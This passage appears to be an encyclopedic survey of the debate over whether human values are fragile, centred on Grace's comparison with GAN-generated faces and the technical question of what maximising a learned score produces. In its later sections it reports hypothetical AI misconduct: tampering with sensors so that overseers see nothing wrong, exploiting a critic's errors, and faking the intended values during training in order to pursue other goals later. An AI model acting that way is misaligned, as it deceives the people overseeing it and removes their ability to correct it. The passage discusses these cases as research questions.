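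He expected readers to object that an intelligent mind would notice its mistake, and replied that it would not be making one by its own values, and would not spontaneously acquire human values that overruled them. He also denied that every successful mind must get bored, arguing that most possible maximisers would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. The essay mostly states this conclusion, and Yudkowsky wrote that the full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts.

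All three examples remove a whole component of human value. Yudkowsky also warned against disturbing values "in the wrong dimension", but he gave no example of a value that was present and slightly wrong.

### Grace's comparison with generated faces

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2019 that such examples describe a person who tries to write down human values and forgets something, as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system also learns faces imperfectly, but the faces it generates usually look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values, even if somewhat off, would be much closer to human ones than values someone had written out.

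Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, developed the comparison as one of several possible gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. Her reasoning has four premises:

1. Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive the complete removal of a component, which says little about smaller errors.
2. Systems that learn from many examples tend to make small errors and seldom leave a component out.
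3. AI could learn human values from examples in much the same way.
4. Many value systems close to her own would also lead to futures that she would consider good.

If all four hold, an AI trained on human values would easily end up with values that are good enough. The generated faces are her evidence for the second premise. She wrote that almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com had blatantly unusual anatomy, though she remembered one made of neon green goo, and she showed eight that she had not selected. In her view, an adult trying to write down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

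Eight good faces are weak evidence on their own, because a generator that got 30% of its faces wrong would still produce eight good ones in a row about 6% of the time. But Grace had seen more than eight, and the flaws researchers have found in these networks' faces are mostly the kind she describes, such as mismatched earrings and irregular pupils.

The second premise is less secure for things that are rare in the training data. In Bau and colleagues' tests, Progressive GAN replaced large human figures and fences with plausible scenery. Each picture looked complete, so a viewer who saw only a few samples would not notice what was missing. A face generator could hardly leave out noses, because nearly every training photograph shows one and the discriminator would soon reject faces without them. An AI may miss some human values as Progressive GAN missed fences, if those values seldom affect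 the behaviour it learns from.

### The maximally facelike image

Ronny Fernandez, who took part in the debate, asked several researchers on Twitter what they thought of Grace's essay. Nate Soares, then running MIRI, replied to the part about faces with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AI can work out what a face is, but the most facelike thing it can produce does not look much like a human face. He described this as one of many objections.

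The commenter cfoster0 thought the request was confused. A machine-learning researcher would normally take it to mean the face at the point of highest probability density in the latent space. For a GAN, that means setting all the numbers in the latent code to zero. StyleGAN2-ADA produces an ordinary human face from such a code. cfoster0 also objected that nobody uses a face generator to find the image with the highest discriminator score, if that was what Soares meant instead.

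The all-zero code is a poor test even of the first interpretation. Under a normal distribution in 512 dimensions, zero has the highest density, about $e^{256}$ or $10^{111}$ times that of a typical code, but there is so little volume near zero that random codes practically never fall there. Their length is nearly always close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. StyleGAN then rescales every code to exactly that length, so no code is more likely than any other. The all-zero code has no direction, so rescaling leaves it at zero, an input that the mapping network never received in training.

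The result is still mildly reassuring because the generator handled an unfamiliar input well. But it is not very surprising, since zero lies at the centre of the training codes and the average W code also gives a clean face.

### Likeliest code, likeliest image and highest score

The most likely latent code, the most likely image and the image with the highest discriminator score can all be different. Suppose a generator has only four possible codes and makes only three images, because two of the codes produce the same image. The last column uses Goodfellow's formula for the best possible discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$.

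| Image | Codes that produce it | Share of generated images | Share of photographs | Discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, drawn 30% of the time | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| B | Two, each drawn 25% of the time | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |
| C | One, drawn 20% of the time | 20% | 30% | 0.60 |

The most likely code produces image A, but the most likely image is B, because two codes produce it. Image C has the highest discriminator score, although the generator makes it least often. *Stereotype-Free Classification of Fictitious Faces* (2020) explains that the discriminator gives high values where real images are denser than generated ones. A high score therefore indicates that the generator makes too few images of that kind, not that the face is typical.

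The same thing happens with continuous codes, because a generator compresses some regions of the latent space and stretches others. If the code is a single number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and the generator outputs $e^z$, the most likely code is 0, which gives an output of 1. But the outputs are densest at about 0.37, because the generator compresses the negative codes into the range between 0 and 1.

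*A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) notes that when the generator is perfect, the best discriminator gives 0.5 to real and generated images alike. Its scores then cannot identify a most facelike image. Trained discriminators do not become this uniform, and their scores still carry some information.

Nearly all arrangements of three million pixel values look like neither photographs nor generated faces. For these, Goodfellow's formula gives zero divided by zero, so the theory does not determine the discriminator's score, and training includes no examples to learn it from. A search that can change every pixel can easily end up among such images.

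*Tarsier* (2020), which searches for better inputs to a network that enlarges photographs, deals with a milder version of this problem. The paper expects the discriminator to be inaccurate for images made from extreme random inputs, because such images were rare in its training. The method therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic realism score and judges each picture by its worst 128×128 patch.

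A different training method could make the score more meaningful. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) calls the lack of sensible density estimates a fundamental limitation of ordinary adversarial training, and proposes a discriminator that recovers the density of the data. In theory, the image that this discriminator scored highest would be the most likely one, but it still might not be typical. One commenter pointed out that the most likely essay, according to a language model, could be a single word or the same word over and over.

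So Soares was asking about scores, but cfoster0 used a picture to answer a question about codes. Whether Soares's question matters depends on how a future AI would use what it had learned about human values.

### Why an AI might maximise its score

Soares's defenders argued that a face generator is the wrong analogy for a value system, because a generator turns random numbers into typical faces, while a utility function scores possible futures by how good they are. An AI using a utility function would look for the future with the highest score. One commenter compared this to writing an excellent essay, which requires a reliable sense of what makes an essay good as well as the ability to produce typical ones.

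If a learned score is accurate for most futures but far too high for a few, ordinary testing may miss those few, but a search for the highest-scoring future will tend to select one of them.

Critics answered that an AI does not have to plan by maximising a score. A diffusion model can sample images from the distribution of realistic pictures that fit a description, and an AI could in principle similarly sample plans from the distribution of realistic plans that achieve a goal. The critics saw the success of generators as evidence that modern AI works differently from the maximisers that Yudkowsky and others had imagined.

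Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, doubted that sampling from an existing distribution would be enough. The faces show that AI can do this well, but people will want AI to do things that no human can do, for which there are no examples to imitate. The obvious way to go further with faces would be to optimise against a discriminator, but Jenner and Treutlein stated that the image a discriminator rates most facelike is not a face.

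Nobody in the exchange produced such an image. One participant predicted it would look at least as strange as pictures from DeepDream, an early method for exaggerating what a network detects, but admitted not having tried to make one.

### What happens when a search maximises a score

The nearest established method is feature visualisation, in which researchers adjust an image's pixels to make a chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible. Without constraints, they get noise and meaningless fine patterns that still cause a very strong response. Constraints such as penalising noise or requiring the response to survive small shifts of the image produce recognisable shapes. In 2019, one of Grace's readers suggested looking at the image that a classifier scores as most catlike, and wondered whether the noisy results of feature visualisation settled the matter.

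*A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) gives numbers for this kind of failure. The Inception Score measures generated images with a classifier that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object:

$$\ln(\text{Inception Score}) = H(y) - H(y\mid x) \le \ln(1000)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class across the whole set of images, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty once the image is known. The score reaches its maximum of 1,000 when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 for every image and all the classes are equally common.

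The researchers started from random pixels and made 100 small changes to each image to raise the probability of a chosen class. These images scored 986.10. When they started instead from the output of a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the images looked realistic and scored 900.10. For comparison, the GAN in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* scored 7.07 on the same dataset.

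Both sides can find some support in this experiment. A near-perfect score is almost no evidence that an image is realistic, which supports Soares's general worry. But the result depended on the starting point, and some of the images with enormous scores looked fairly normal. A single image found by searching for a high score, whether it looks human or strange, would therefore not prove what other searches would find.

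Training a classifier differently can improve the search. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues used classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause mistakes. During training, a program alters each image, within a limit, to mislead the classifier as much as possible, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway. When the researchers adjusted images to raise such a classifier's score for a chosen class, they got recognisable images of that class.

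This is the best evidence against the idea that maximising a learned score must produce nonsense. It also conflicts with one critic's claim that a discriminator learns only the boundaries between categories and so contains too little information to generate good images. However, Santurkar's team limited how far the search could move from its starting image, and a classifier that resists small changes may still behave badly when the search is unlimited. Their classifiers also recognised kinds of object, so the result does not show what image would get the highest score from a face discriminator.

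Energy-based models are a second example, this time with faces. These networks give each image an energy, which should be low for realistic images, and researchers generate pictures by repeatedly changing pixels to lower it. *A Near-Optimal Gradient Flow for Learning Neural Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports faces generated this way from a small network trained on CelebA. This works because training includes the same kind of search and raises the energy of any unrealistic images it produces. A GAN's discriminator trains on the generator's images instead, so its training doesn't correct the flaws that a search over pixels finds.

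### Experiments with face discriminators

The closest experiments with NVIDIA's own discriminators come from artists. In *Discriminator Synthesis*, Porres (2021) applied DeepDream to StyleGAN2 discriminators, including some trained on FFHQ. The program altered an FFHQ photograph, at several sizes, to strengthen the response of a chosen layer. The published pictures exaggerate features from intermediate layers. According to Porres, the final layers, including the one that gives the realness score, added little of interest. He did not expect the network's distinction between real and fake to correspond to features that make sense to human eyes.

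These pictures don't answer Soares's question either, because they mainly maximise intermediate features. A layer that responds to curls of hair may respond most strongly to an image covered in curls, even if the whole discriminator would reject it.

In *Amplifying The Uncanny*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2020) took a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, froze its discriminator, and retrained the generator to make images that the discriminator's final score would classify as fake, the opposite of the usual goal. After 500 updates, the faces had turned red, with blue around the eyes, and the hair had a repeating texture. After 2,000, nearly every code produced the same almost abstract image, with human features barely visible.

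A search for the least realistic image would be unlikely to produce normal faces, so the collapse is little evidence about the most realistic one. The results were more informative when Broad and colleagues repeated the process with networks saved at other points in training. One version produced muddy, washed-out faces, and another produced hard, geometric noses and mouths. What the discriminator classes as fake depends on the generator's flaws at that point in training, so its score is a poor candidate for a fixed standard of what a face is. StyleGAN3's discriminator also gave unequal scores to people of different races, which is another reason not to treat the score as such a standard.

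Another commenter predicted that a generator would also drift from human faces if it kept training against a frozen discriminator that rewarded realism. This is plausible, since training against a fixed discriminator also encourages mode collapse. The commenter saw a parallel in reinforcement learning, where one network often chooses actions and a second network, the critic, scores them. If people stop giving the critic new labels, the first network can learn actions that exploit the critic's errors.

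### Limiting the search

There are uses of a score that lie between plain sampling and maximisation. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) describes a mild one, in which the discriminator decides which generated images to keep. If the discriminator were ideal, its score $D$ would reveal how common an image is among photographs relative to generated images:

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

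Scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to ratios of 3, 1 and 1/3. If 3 is the highest ratio, the program keeps every image that scores 0.75, a third of those that score 0.5 and a ninth of those that score 0.25. The remaining images have the same distribution as the photographs. The method only filters images the generator already makes, so it does not rely on scores for the strange images that an open search could find.

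*GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) describes a stronger search that still uses a generator to keep the images realistic. It looks for the latent code

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; f(G(z)) + \lambda \log p_z(z)$$

where $f$ is the response that the researchers want to maximise, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours likely codes. With a large $\lambda$, the search stays close to the likeliest code, which is all zeros if the codes follow a normal distribution. With $\lambda = 0$, it can go anywhere the generator allows. The researchers would have preferred to use the probability of the image, but they could not compute it and assumed that the probability of the code was a good substitute. As the $e^z$ example shows, this is only an approximation.

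Participants in the debate disagreed about whether such limits would suit a planning AI. One of Soares's defenders accepted that the limits keep images realistic, but argued that they sacrifice quality for typicality. This matters little with faces, since people want typical faces. But if the best futures look very different from anything in the past, an AI that stays close to familiar plans will not find them. The defender also predicted that it would be very hard to get good faces from a diffusion model trained on every other kind of image, even with a classifier to guide it.

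A critic of Soares replied that developers can retrain the generator and the score together as an AI encounters new situations. He also acknowledged that when a diffusion model makes plans, giving the score more weight produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. This looks like a milder form of what happens when an unconstrained search maximises a classifier's response.

### Does learned similarity match human similarity?

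Grace's argument depends on learned values being close to human ones. In response to her 2019 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how to measure that closeness. Two sets of values that seem close to a person may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. Wentworth argued that nobody knows the right measure of distance or how to write it down, and that value is certainly fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

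Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Simple rules for recognising objects or speech would be fragile too, yet trained networks do these tasks well. He took adversarial examples as a sign that image datasets are too limited for a network to learn the concepts people use. He expected that a network with touch, sound, more varied images and a chance to interact with the world would learn roughly the same concept of a tree as humans.

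Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect this to carry over to values. People can usually tell whether something is a tree, but they do not know exactly what their own values are. He thought a prediction that a network's concept would probably match the human one was useless for safety without a way to verify the match. He compared relying on such a prediction to building the world's largest bridge by scaling up a standard design without first running a simulation.

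Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, not guaranteeing it. He also did not want AI to guess human values and maximise the guess. He preferred an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without a complete theory of an employer's values.

Research on generated faces offers some support to both sides. The features used to compute FID respond strongly to hats and weakly to changes in the eyes, so a learned measure can differ from human judgement in ways its users do not expect. But the distance used for perceptual path length was weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity, so people can correct such a measure when they can judge the results themselves. Wentworth doubted that people could judge the results when the measure is of human values.

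### When small errors do great harm

Fernandez, discussing Grace's essay with Ege Erdil of the forecasting organisation Epoch, suggested a way to measure the distance between two value systems. Let $U$ be a person's utility function and $U'$ an AI's. If $s^*$ is the best possible future according to $U$ and $s'$ the best according to $U'$, the distance is

$$d = U(s^*) - U(s')$$

It is the value that the person loses if the AI gets its way completely. Jenner and Treutlein pointed out that this loss is small if the two functions never differ by much. Suppose they differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every possible future. Then

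$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \epsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \epsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\epsilon$$

The middle step holds because the AI rates $s'$ highest. If its error is at most 1 everywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, the person loses at most 2 points, however powerful the AI is. Grace's fourth premise is correct for errors of this kind.

The guarantee fails if the error is small on average but large somewhere. Say there are 1,000 possible futures, and the AI's function is exact for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 100. The last is worth −100, but the AI's function gives it 101. The average error is about 0.2. An AI that chose a future at random would pick the bad one once in 1,000 times, but a maximiser would pick it every time and end up 200 points below the best future.

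Jenner and Treutlein expect errors of this second kind. Their example is a future in which an AI tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. If the AI has learned its values from human approval, it may score this future very highly, because those people cannot see what has gone wrong. They conclude that human values are robust to small errors spread evenly over all futures, but not to confusing how the world is with how people believe it to be.

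How much harm an error does also depends on its direction. Wentworth described a rough model of this, in which value falls with the square of the distance from the best future:

$$u(w) \approx u(w^*) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,\delta_i^2$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how far the future $w$ lies from the best future $w^*$ in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is how much people care about that direction. An error of 0.5 subtracts 12.5 points when $\lambda = 100$, but only about a thousandth of a point when $\lambda = 0.01$. Wentworth said the model had many problems, but it explains how someone can find a small change to a value harmless in one case and disastrous in another.

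The damage also depends on what the AI can do with its mistaken values. A long review of the 2019 exchange argued that people were talking past each other because they imagined different AI systems. Someone who pictures one AI that suddenly takes over and maximises a fixed function will call value fragile, while someone who pictures many AI systems that people can correct over time may not, even if both agree about the size of the initial error. Grace had made a similar point in 2019, writing that the outcome depends on whether people can correct AI faster than it gains influence.

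Fernandez's measure may be too strict to separate acceptable values from dangerous ones, since he and Erdil both expected $d$ to be very large even between the two of them. Grace had argued that people's values also differ, perhaps even after long reflection. She wrote that if an AI's values fell within the human range, its control of the future would be no worse in expectation than control by other people. That may not be reassuring if any single set of values, applied with unlimited power, would lead to a bad future for most other people.

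### Rare failures and plans that people cannot check

Erdil thought the generated faces were weak evidence because the stakes are low. He expected at least one or two very unrealistic faces among a million from the website. Such a failure does almost no harm, and developers can use it to improve the network. He credited the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

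When one mistake can be catastrophic, a low average error rate is not enough. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each decision has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million decisions. Erdil added that an AI will meet situations that did not occur in training, where its error rate could be higher than in any test. Generating faces doesn't test this, because the generator's random input codes always come from the same distribution as in training.

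Fernandez thought Grace's discussion of values was the strongest part of her essay, but the conversation led him to what he considered an important difference between judging faces and judging plans. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a human face, so training can correct nearly any visible mistake. His example of a plan that people can't judge so well was making sure a diamond is still in a room, since a thief might leave everything looking normal.

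Another commenter objected that people are not perfect at recognising faces either. The experiments with StyleGAN2 appear to support this, since participants took selected synthetic White faces for real people more often than they did photographs. But they were judging whether a person exists, which a picture can misrepresent. Looking right is enough if someone only wants a picture that looks like a face, but a plan has to do more than look good. Synthetic portraits that easily pass for photographs illustrate how training can produce something that looks convincing without being what it appears to be.

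People's opinions of the comparison did not follow their overall views on AI risk. Erdil said he was less worried than Grace, yet he found her arguments unconvincing. Fernandez was much more worried than she was and had thought her point about learned values was good.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Several commenters thought the comparison missed the point. They argued that a superintelligent AI would understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry and engineering. The difficulty, in their view, is making it act on those values, and showing that a system can learn what a face is does nothing to solve that.

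Others answered that timing matters, because developers have to give an AI its goals before it becomes too powerful to correct. It therefore helps if fairly weak systems can already learn a detailed model of human values, which developers could use to train a later AI. On this view, the success of deep learning with faces and other complex subjects removes one obstacle.

The two groups also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had ever expected learning to be the obstacle. In 2008, he had treated it as naive to try to make a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, later learned chess in a broadly similar way, from games against itself. One commenter took this as evidence that he had underestimated what networks could learn.

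They disagreed most about another of his examples, in which an AI trained to value human smiles fills the universe with molecular smiley faces. Some read it as a prediction that the AI would not learn to tell a happy person from a picture of a smile. Others said the AI would fully understand what people had wanted but would have acquired a different goal.

Evidence from face generators cannot show which of these readings is right. StyleGAN has no goals beyond the images it produces, so it could not learn what a face is and then pursue something else. Grace recognised that another AI might understand that it was in training and imitate the values its developers wanted, in order to pursue other goals later. Its real values could then be "just about anything", even if its behaviour in training looked as good as the eight faces. She limited her optimism to the case in which developers avoid creating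 such a system.
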